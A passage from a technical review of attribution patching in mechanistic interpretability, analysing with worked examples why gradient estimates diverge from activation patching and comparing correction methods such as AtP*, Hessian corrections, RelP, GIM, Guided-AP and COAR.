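This is close to zero when sⱼ is close to 0, and also when sⱼ is close to 1, because the weights on all the other positions are then tiny. In both cases the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes in the match value barely move the weights. A large change can still move them a lot.

Suppose a patch changes only one key in an attention head. The attention weight on that key's position is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the position's attention score minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other scores. At x = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If the patch lowers x to −6, the gradient estimate of the drop in weight is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, but the actual drop is 0.995. A key that controls whether the head attends to the crucial word could therefore rank near the bottom.

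The error depends on where the patch starts. At x = 0 the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so for a patch that lowers x to −6, the gradient predicts a fall of 1.5, three times the true fall of 0.5. For the opposite patch, which starts at −6, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.015, about 34 times too small. Noising and denoising can therefore give very different estimates of the same key's importance, even with the same two prompts.

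Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that gives Barcelona and asks for its country and a contrast prompt about Beijing. Many keys and queries with large measured effects had low estimated ranks, and many of those also produced large changes in attention weights. Their remedy, which they call the QK fix, is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

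corrected estimate = sum over positions of (patched weight − clean weight) × gradient at that weight

In the example, the fix gives the correct fall in the weight, 0.995. Correcting the keys naively would be slow, because each patched key changes the weights for every query after it. But changing one key leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions, so a single number per key and query is enough. With that shortcut, correcting all the keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes. However, the fix removes only the error from the attention step right after the patch, and Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinear responses further downstream.

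The gradient in Edin and colleagues' formula also vanishes if the positions with substantial weight all have the same g. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two positions with identical values. Suppressing either one shifts its weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged, while suppressing both changes it. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Unlike in saturation, the estimate is right here, because changing either match value alone has no measured effect. The estimate is still zero after the QK fix. Cases like this don't lower the correlation between estimates and the measured effects of single patches, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule them out.

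### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can push the score up directly while a later component that reads its output pushes the score down. Suppose the direct effect of a patch is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimate is right about the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the total comes out as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Understating the indirect effect by 10% gives 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, just under twice the true value. So a modest error in estimating one path can push an important component far down the ranking.

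Kramár and colleagues' second fix, GradDrop, is meant to catch these components. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

GradDrop estimate = 1/(L − 1) × sum over the L layers of |estimate with that layer's gradient set to zero|

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers, and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. The estimate is 10 when that layer is dropped, 0 when the component's own layer is dropped, and 0.1 when any of the other ten is dropped. These estimates sum to 11, and dividing by L − 1 = 11 gives 1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, since GradDrop is meant to keep components from disappearing, not to recover their exact size. A component with only a direct effect keeps its original estimate, because dividing by L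 − 1 instead of L makes up for the zero from its own layer.

To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. They then looked at the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which is only possible if the indirect effects oppose the direct one. The third had a ratio of 0, so it had no direct effect to cancel, but two of its indirect paths may have opposed each other. These three neurons, all from one pair of prompts, show that cancellation occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

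GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. It is most useful for a single pair of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging over many pairs already removes much of it. For single pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend combining GradDrop with the QK fix, which they call AtP\*. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

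The AtP\* paper compared methods by the total number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch components one by one, in ranked order, until all the most important ones had been found. On this measure, attribution patching beat every alternative tested, and AtP\* improved on it. It did only slightly worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. But this measure doesn't take the sizes of the estimates into account, and each false alarm adds only one forward pass. The results therefore support using the estimates to shortlist components, but don't show how well they rank the rest.

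Kramár and colleagues also check the components left off the shortlist. They patch random groups of these components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect any one of them could have. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong redundancy among these components would undermine it.

### A response that levels off

If the score rises quickly at the start of a patch and then levels off, the starting slope overstates the whole effect. Suppose the score has risen by 2λ − λ² after a fraction λ of the patch. The starting slope is 2, so the gradient predicts a rise of 2, but the full patch (λ = 1) raises the score by only 1. Such a curve is called concave. The gradient can also understate the size of an effect on a concave curve. If the score changes by −λ − λ², the gradient predicts a fall of 1, but the true fall is 2.

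In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. For the edge with the largest estimate, they moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its contrast value and plotted the score. The score rose slightly along a concave curve that leveled off, and the estimate overstated the rise. The other outlying edges they checked behaved the same way.

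Across all the edges, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.52. Syed and colleagues infer from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are, but this doesn't follow, because a weak correlation can produce a slope below 1 even if neither quantity is larger on average. If this was an ordinary least-squares line, the slope and the R² together imply that the estimates and the measured effects had nearly the same spread. Predicting the estimates from the measured effects would then give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that attribution patching makes edges look half as important as they are.

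The curves are better evidence that the estimates are too high, but only for the edges Syed and colleagues examined. They picked edges with unusually large estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be unusually large if it is too high.

Despite the weak correlation, the estimates were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute size of their estimates and compared the top-ranked edges with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of the three, the ranking recovered the circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that patches edges one at a time and removes those that don't matter. On the one task where they tried it, running ACDC on the edges kept by attribution patching improved the results further.

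These results are compatible because finding a circuit is a different test from predicting effect sizes. On the name task, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25. If the estimates separate circuit edges from the rest that well, the order of edges within each group matters little for finding the circuit. The hand-built circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, and a method's results may still match those circuits when they differ from patching results.

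The choice of score can create curvature too. The KL divergence, a common choice, measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero for every component. Attribution patching from the clean run therefore estimates zero effect for every component, whatever its measured effect. Syed and colleagues used logit differences and similar scores to avoid this.

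Products inside the network can also make estimates too large. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 that feeds both a query and a key. Multiplying it by 4 gives a query of 12, and multiplying it by 5 gives a key of 15. The product of the query and key is 180, so setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180. But the gradient estimate is 360, because it adds the change through the query with the key held at 15 to the change through the key with the query held at 12, and each of these is 180. If the query and key had separate inputs, the estimate for each input would be exactly right.

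### Which components have the largest errors?

Nanda's early results suggested that the estimates work better for attention than for MLPs. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured the difference as a baseline for their own method. They used 100 pairs of name-task prompts, each pair identical except that the two people swap roles. These are the Pearson correlations between plain attribution patching and activation patching in two sizes of GPT-2:

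| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.740 |

Gradient estimates correlate with measured effects much more strongly for attention than for MLPs in both models, but the correlation for attention is much lower in the larger model. Good agreement in GPT-2 Small, where much of this research has been done, is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

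The MLP figures may understate how well gradient estimates rank the MLPs. Nanda found that in GPT-2 Small the first MLP was the only layer output with bad estimates, and one bad estimate can greatly lower a Pearson correlation. Suppose a model has 12 MLPs. The first has a measured effect of 10 but an estimate of 0.55, and the others have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.1, all estimated perfectly. The Pearson correlation is 0.07, but the Spearman correlation is 0.85 because the ranking is mostly right, although it puts the most important MLP seventh.

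Errors seem to be concentrated in a few components. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on the same prompt also tended to have the same sign, and each component's error was similar from one prompt to the next.

These patterns affect rankings differently. If the error is concentrated in a few components, those are badly misranked but most of the others are not. If every estimate on a prompt is too low by the same amount, the ranking by signed effect stays the same, but the ranking by absolute size can change. For example, if every estimate is 0.3 too low, two components with measured effects of 0.3 and −0.2 have estimates of 0 and −0.5, so the second wrongly ranks as larger in absolute size. Averaging over more prompts helps with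 the prompt-specific cancellations that Kramár and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove an error that recurs on every prompt.

### Two robot-control models

Agreement between attribution patching and activation patching also varies between models doing the same job. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the two methods in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which both control robots. Each uses a vision-language model to process camera images and a written instruction, then passes the result to a second transformer, the action expert, which generates the movements.

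Wulff and Cangelosi investigated where in the action expert the instruction makes a difference. They altered the instructions in several ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changing "left" to "right", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the text altogether. They then patched the output of the self-attention step, layer by layer. Their score was the squared error between the model's predicted movement and the one in a recorded demonstration.

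| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

In GR00T, the gradient estimates and the measured effects were in nearly the same order. In π0.5 they were almost unrelated, and the correlation of 0.251 is not clearly different from zero (p = 0.067).

Each data point in these correlations is one layer under one kind of altered instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi report only that they patched a subset of the layers, but their p-values imply 98 data points for GR00T and 63 for π0.5. With seven kinds of alteration, counting nouns and verbs separately, that makes 14 layers for GR00T and 9 for π0.5. The 0.972 therefore partly reflects differences between kinds of alteration. If deleting the instruction has a larger effect than substituting a synonym at every layer, and the estimates reproduce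 this difference, the correlation rises even if the estimates rank the layers incorrectly.

The choice of layers may also have made the estimates look more accurate. Wulff and Cangelosi used the attribution results to decide which layers to patch. This procedure is likely to leave out layers with a small estimate and a large true effect, which is the kind of failure that saturation causes. However, it can't explain the difference between the two models, since they used it for both.

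Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the approximation is less accurate in layers farther from the output, because more nonlinear layers lie in between. This fits π0.5, whose early-layer estimates were often much too small. But depth alone can't explain the errors, because GR00T's action expert has 32 layers and the estimates were accurate in its early layers, where its largest effects also occurred.

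They also suggest that reversing a direction pushes π0.5 past a threshold or into saturation. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates for reversed directions were slightly above zero, at most 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative and dozens of times larger in magnitude. Layer 14 is one of the model's later layers, which is another reason to doubt that depth explains the errors. Some sort of threshold seems plausible, but leaving out the reversed directions barely changes the Pearson correlation, so the estimates must also be poor for the other instructions.

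In GR00T, the instruction reaches the action expert through separate attention layers, while in π0.5 the action expert and the vision-language model share their attention. Wulff and Cangelosi treat architecture only as a hypothesis about why the two models respond differently to language, and they don't test whether it affects the accuracy of the estimates. One could test this by applying each patch in small steps, as Syed and colleagues did. If the score follows a straight line in GR00T and bends sharply in π0.5, the next step would be to find the layer where the bend begins. The squared error also adds some curvature, but in both models.

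### The size of the weight gradient

Ye also found that a ranking based on the size of the weight gradient worked in one setting and failed in another. This isn't a test of attribution patching, because the size of the weight gradient doesn't estimate the effect of any particular patch.

Ye trained small transformers either to reverse a list of numbers or to sort it. Each model had 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP in each of its four layers. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven. Ye ranked the components twice, once by their weight gradients and once by how much accuracy fell when a component's output was replaced with its average. Ye repeated this for several models that differed only in their random starting point.

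| Task | Models | Mean Spearman | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.64 |

Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34. With only 20 components, a correlation must be at least about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. All nine reversal models reach that threshold, but only three of the ten sorting models do. For sorting, the weight gradient seems to be somewhat informative on average, but it would be unwise to rely on it in any one model.

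Gradient estimates miss measured effects partly because the weight gradient depends heavily on the layer. In the sorting models, the average gradient for attention heads was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last. Ye found many heads with large gradients and small ablation effects in the second layer, called "Gradient Bloats", and many with small gradients and large ablation effects in the last layer, called "Hidden Heroes". Attribution patching uses a different gradient, so it may not favour the same layers. The weight gradient and the ablation effect are also based on different outcomes. The gradient comes from the model's prediction error, which varies smoothly, whereas the ablation effect is the change in the share of lists that the model gets entirely right.

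Ye attributes the failure on sorting to redundancy. Ablating one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. The joint drop is 14 times the average single drop, which Ye describes as 14 times more damage than the individual results predict. However, if the components didn't interact, the joint drop would equal the sum of the single drops, so removing 14 independent components would also give a ratio of 14.

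How far the joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops depends on how many heads Ye removed together, which the paper doesn't make clear. It counts 35 bloats across the ten models, or 3.5 per model. If Ye removed all of them, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that sum. If Ye removed only two per model, the joint drop would be about seven times the sum. Either excess is substantial, but it doesn't appear in every model. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, which is less than two single drops combined.

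Selection makes the excess look larger than it is. A component counts as a bloat only if it ranks at least six places lower by ablation than by gradient, so components whose single drops came out low by chance are more likely to qualify. In two models the average single drop was negative. Measuring the single drops again on new lists would remove this bias.

The study also needs a comparison with other groups of heads. A list counts as correct only if every number in it is right, so small disruptions may have little effect separately but ruin most lists together, even if no head backs up another. If removing the same number of randomly chosen heads produced a similar excess, the result would reflect this measure of accuracy more than redundancy among bloats.

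Even if the redundancy is real, the gradient ranking may not be the one at fault. In a separate test on sorting, Ye removed the two most extreme bloats and the two most extreme heroes. Removing the bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, and removing the heroes lowered it by 13.9. Results varied widely between models, but on average, keeping the components with large gradients and pruning the others would have been the better choice on this task.

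## Can corrected estimates recover the measured ranking?

Researchers can make gradient estimates more accurate without patching every component by following the response beyond its starting slope, changing the backpropagation rules, or using a limited number of real interventions to correct or replace the estimates. These methods often reduce errors substantially, especially for the most important components, but there is less evidence that they improve the overall ranking. Zhang and Wang found that their correction barely changed the rank correlation with patching.

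### Averaging the gradient along a patch

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the start of a patch with its average along the patch. In the four-component example, this gave exactly the measured drops for A and E. In practice, one evaluates the gradient at S points along the way:

estimate = (average of the gradients at the S points) · (contrast activation − clean activation)

In its per-component form, the method changes one component's activation gradually and recomputes the later layers at each step. With enough steps, the estimate equals the measured effect, but S steps require S forward and backward passes for each component. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching the same heads measures their effects exactly with 1,024 forward passes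 per prompt. The per-component form is therefore useful for studying gradient methods, but it doesn't save compute over patching.

The all-at-once form moves every component together, so it needs only S forward and backward passes for the whole network. EAP-IG, a popular method for finding circuits, works this way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the method as averaging the gradient along a straight line between the two inputs, then multiplying that average by each component's change in activation.

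The two forms estimate different things. In the earlier example, where the score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, the per-component form correctly gives −6 for each. The all-at-once form shrinks both activations together, so the gradient for the first falls from 3 to 0 and averages 1.5. This gives an estimate of 1.5 × (−2) = −3, and the second activation also gets −3. These estimates add up to the effect of removing both activations, but each is only half the effect of removing either one alone.

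### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang start from their formula for the error, which is ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder that depends on the cube of the patch's size. They calculate the Hessian term and add it to the estimate:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The correction needs only the vector Hδ, which can be computed without the whole Hessian by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. If the score changes by 2λ − λ² after a fraction λ of the patch, as in the earlier example of a response that levels off, the gradient predicts a rise of 2 for the full patch and the Hessian term subtracts 1, giving the true rise of exactly 1.

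The Hessian has to cover the whole network after the component. Using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function takes less computation, but Zhang and Wang found that this curvature had almost no correlation (0.04) with that of the whole path, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Corrections based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

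A second-order correction can also be badly wrong when the patch is large. Suppose a patch lowers x from 2 to −6 in the earlier formula for an attention weight, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weight falls by 0.88. The gradient happens to predict this well, with a fall of 0.84, but adding the Hessian term gives a fall of 3.40, which is more than the weight's starting value of 0.88. The curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the response six or eight units away.

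Zhang and Wang's remedy is to split the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the Hessian term at the start of each. This reduces the bound on the remaining error from L‖δ‖³/6 to L‖δ‖³/(6K²). In the attention example, the estimated fall with five steps is 0.91.

They tested the corrections on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. These are five of the fourteen results:

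| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

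The five-step correction worked very well on the name task in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, as in the attention example, and the five-step correction reduced the error to slightly below its original level. On factual prompts, all the corrections left most of the error.

The remaining errors are puzzling because per-head integrated gradients must approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M's name task, however, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. On Gemma-2-2B's factual prompts, integrated gradients and the five-step correction had almost the same large error, although they follow the curve in different ways. This suggests that both calculations had nearly converged, but to something other than the effect that patching measured. For example, they might have changed the activation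 at different token positions from patching. This is only an inference from the error figures, but running integrated gradients on a single head with several hundred steps could test it.

It also weakens one of the paper's claims about compute. Zhang and Wang report that the five-step correction beat 35-step integrated gradients on Pythia-410M with 3.5 times less compute. But ten-step integrated gradients used the same compute as the five-step correction and had a slightly lower error, so the extra 25 steps did not reduce the error.

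The benefit also depends on the type of component. For neurons, the one-step correction removed 56% to 67% of the typical error when the patch replaced the input to the activation function, but only 2% to 7% when it replaced the output. Estimates for outputs were already accurate to within about 6%, because patching the output bypasses the neuron's own nonlinearity.

### Smaller errors, nearly the same ranking

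Zhang and Wang compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For uncorrected estimates, τ ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the name task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. If there are no ties, the estimates put between 68% and 86% of pairs in the right order. The one-step correction changed τ by between −0.001 and +0.015 on the six tasks that have figures for it.

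Part of the reason is that most pairs consist of unimportant heads. In GPT-2 Small, 74% of the pairs contain none of the top 20 heads, so large improvements at the top can leave τ almost unchanged. A general reduction in error should still improve the order of the other heads, and on Gemma-2-2B the correction reduced the median error for a head on one prompt from 7.4% to 0.8%. But a median can hide a few very large errors, and these may dominate each head's average score over many prompts, which determines its rank.

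The one-step correction can bring a high-ranking head's estimated rank closer to its measured rank. For example, head 4.11 of GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated names, has a patching effect of 0.765 on the name task, the 7th highest of the 144 heads. Its gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks 27th, so a researcher who kept the 20 highest-ranked heads would miss it. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

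Zhang and Wang report that the correction increased the overlap with patching's top 20 from 95% to 100%, or from 19 heads to all 20. The added head is 4.11. Including it matters if the purpose is to find the circuit, but this is a single case. On another task, where GPT-2 Small must complete a date range with a later year, the five-step correction increased the average overlap among the top five heads from 70% to 83%.

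### Knowing which estimates to distrust

The Hessian term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, on which higher values mean less reliable estimates:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |gradient estimate|)

The score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. For head 4.11 it is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and 36% of the flagged ones were that wrong, compared with about 16% of all estimates, as implied by these figures. The score is therefore informative but raises many false alarms.

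Zhang and Wang recommend computing R for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. But R contains the Hessian term, so computing R already gives the one-step correction. Flagging saves compute only if R comes from an approximation that takes less compute, or if the next step takes more, such as a five-step correction. It would be better to patch the flagged components, which takes one forward pass each and leaves no error.

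The compute required also depends on whether many components can be corrected together. Zhang and Wang say that two backward passes per prompt can serve the whole network, with each component's correction read off a shared product Hδ. But if δ contains the changes to all components, that product includes interactions between them. In the product example, the Hessian term for one activation alone is zero, and the gradient estimate of −6 is already right. The shared calculation would add 3 and give −3, the same as all-at-once integrated gradients. Correcting the components separately avoids this, but correcting each one then takes more compute than patching it. Zhang and Wang report compute both per head and for the shared calculation, so it is unclear which version produced the main results.

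### Changing the rules of backpropagation

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the form of the gradient estimate but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. That method passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer, with rules meant to preserve the total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use these rules for transformers:

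- In normalisation layers, treat the scale as a constant.
- In attention heads, treat the attention weights as constants.
- In activation functions, use the ratio of output to input as the slope.
- Where the network multiplies two signals, give each half of the credit.

The procedure still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Its activation rule replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio of output to input. For example, SiLU, a common activation function, turns an input of 2 into 1.76, so the ratio is 0.88, while the slope at that point is 1.09. If a patch lowers the input to 0, the output falls by 1.76. The ratio gives exactly this change, while the gradient gives 2.18. If the patch lowers the input only to 1, the output falls by 1.03, and the gradient's estimate of 1.09 is closer than the ratio's 0.88. The rule therefore suits patches that remove an activation.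 Patching usually substitutes the activation from a similar prompt instead, and the rule may not help there.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP matched patching better than plain gradient estimates did on the name task across eight models. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with patching was 0.006 for gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP.

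That is a large improvement, but the ranking may have improved less. In the earlier example with 12 MLPs, correcting the one bad estimate would raise the Pearson correlation from 0.07 to 1, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.85 to 1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues would need to report Spearman correlations to show how much the ranking improved in GPT-2 Large.

Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, it also gives a component no credit for influencing where a later head attends, even when that is why the component matters. Edin and colleagues object to an earlier method with the same rule, arguing that the rule may discard crucial information.

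Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG often disagree. Across five models and six tasks, the average Spearman correlation between the two methods' scores for heads and MLPs was 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Two rankings that correlate at 0.36 can't both correlate above 0.82 with a third, so at least one method must differ noticeably from patching on a typical example. Some disagreement is expected because the methods estimate different quantities, but researchers can't treat them as interchangeable.

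*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output direction and carries it backwards through the network. This gives an "effective target" at each point in the residual stream, which is the direction in which a write would raise the chosen token's logit after the later layers process it. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that target. The score resembles a direct contribution but also includes indirect effects.

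The later layers aren't linear, so the method freezes their activations and splits the credit between paths. In an attention head, half goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. In an MLP, half goes through the gate, which controls how strongly each neuron fires, and half through the signal that the gate multiplies. Jantsch and colleagues found that scores for individual components were most accurate when the queries, keys and gates received about 80% of the credit, but they chose an even split because it also worked well for scoring input tokens.

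The method takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no contrast prompt. On long question-answering prompts, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371. But without a contrast prompt, it can give a high score to a component that writes the same thing on every prompt, as a direct contribution can.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the method's ranking by removing and restoring the top components in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual prompts, its combined score was 123.5, much better than the 81.4 for gradient estimates. On the name task, it scored 86.9 against 84.4, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. The method agreed closely with patching on the heads that matter, but much less across all heads. They also warn that the method leaves out second-order interactions and may do worse where components work closely together.

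### Should an estimate predict the effect of a single patch?

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. They borrow an example of overdetermination from Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and only preventing both shots would have saved him.

Attention self-repair has the same structure. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the attention weights and increases the gradient for the attention scores involved. Suppose three positions have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The ordinary gradient for the first score is only about 0.0017, because lowering that score would mostly shift attention to the second position, which has the same value. At a temperature of 2, the third position gets more weight, and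 the gradient grows at least fivefold. Like RelP, GIM also freezes the normalisation scale and halves the gradient at products.

These changes should make GIM worse at predicting single patches, since the ordinary gradient correctly indicates that suppressing one of the scores would change little. Zhang and Wang did find that GIM had larger errors than plain attribution patching for the top five heads on 12 of 13 tests. For GPT-2 Small on the name task, the error rose from 18% to 55%, and the overlap with patching's top five heads fell from 88% to 75%. But in a smaller comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the typical error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

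GIM did much better at the task Edin and colleagues built it for. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests rankings of edges by keeping the top-ranked ones, replacing the rest with activations from a contrast prompt, and measuring how much of the original logit difference remains. The benchmark averages this over circuits of different sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain gradient estimates. GIM only matched EAP-IG on a second measure, which penalises circuits for departing from the full model's behaviour in either direction.

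The benchmark also includes rankings from patching each edge separately. GIM scored 2.24 against patching's 2.30 for GPT-2 Small on the name task, 2.02 against 1.21 for a small Qwen model on the same task, and 2.47 against 0.85 for that Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. In both Qwen cases, a perfect estimate of every single-edge effect would have produced a worse circuit than GIM did. An estimate that gets single-edge effects wrong can therefore be better for choosing which edges to keep together.

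This success doesn't show that GIM estimates joint effects accurately in general. Edin and colleagues say they assume that every change affects all the interacting attention scores, which isn't always true. They also call the halving rule too coarse, because one component may feed mostly into the query and hardly into the key. In the product example, where the two activations come from separate sources, halving gives −3 for each instead of the correct −6.

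The new softmax rule may also contribute less than the other two rules. In a related test on input tokens, using Gemma-2-2B and yes-or-no questions, the method's score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax rule, to 0.37 without the frozen normalisation, and to 0.09 without the halving. Edin and colleagues expect such results to carry over to circuits, but didn't run the same comparison there.

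### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, patches a small sample of components and uses the observed errors to correct the estimates for the rest. Its simpler version, which works on one prompt, sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their gradient estimates, patches a few from each, and finds the median error. It adds that median to every estimate it hasn't checked, then uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

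Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons, with 256 exact measurements per layer. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 of these neurons per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

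This version can hardly improve the ranking of the components it doesn't measure, because it adds the same number to all their estimates. That leaves their signed order unchanged, and it changes their order by absolute size only when the shift affects the size of positive and negative estimates differently. The top of the list is accurate mainly because Guided-AP patches those components. Patching the components with the largest estimates, without any shift, also found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

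The other version of Guided-AP can change the order because it learns a separate correction for each component. It patches components on calibration prompts, averages the error in each component's estimates, and adds that average to the component's average estimate on new prompts. On factual prompts in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in attention heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, even though the calibration measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the same measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave errors 6 to 15 times larger. The errors in the uncorrected estimates seem to vary less between prompts than the effects do.

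On the name task, the same correction increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured each head mostly on prompts where its gradient estimate was large, and its error on those prompts may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the average error. If a head's average error is 0.1 but its error on the calibration prompts averages 0.3, subtracting 0.3 leaves an average error of 0.2 in the opposite direction.

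They found that calibration did not reliably improve identification of the ten most important heads, even where the average error fell sharply. Where calibration helped, they project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as it used. For a study of a few dozen prompts, patching the leading candidates is the better use of compute.

### Fitting additive scores to ablations

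Instead of starting from gradients, one can ablate many random sets of components and fit scores to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR. For a given input, they look for one weight per component such that

score after an ablation ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the components left in place

They found the weights by linear regression. For a small image classifier with 2,306 filters, they ran 50,000 ablations, about 22 times the number of filters, and removed a new random 10% of the filters in each. For a vision transformer with 82,944 components, they ran 200,000 ablations and removed 5% of the components in each. They then tested whether the sum predicted the effects of new random ablations.

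COAR predicted the results well, even though the networks are far from additive. In all three image models that Shah and colleagues tested, its predictions correlated more strongly with the results than those of four alternatives, including gradient estimates and scores from ablating one component at a time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge there was no obvious reason to expect an additive model to work.

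The four-component network from earlier shows how it can work and what it misses. There are 16 ways to remove some, all or none of the components, and each produces a score. The last column gives the weights that best fit all 16 scores, and the bottom row gives the Pearson correlation between each column's additive predictions and the true scores.

| | Direct contribution | Gradient estimate | Single drop | Fitted weight |
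|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| E | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Correlation over 16 ablations | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

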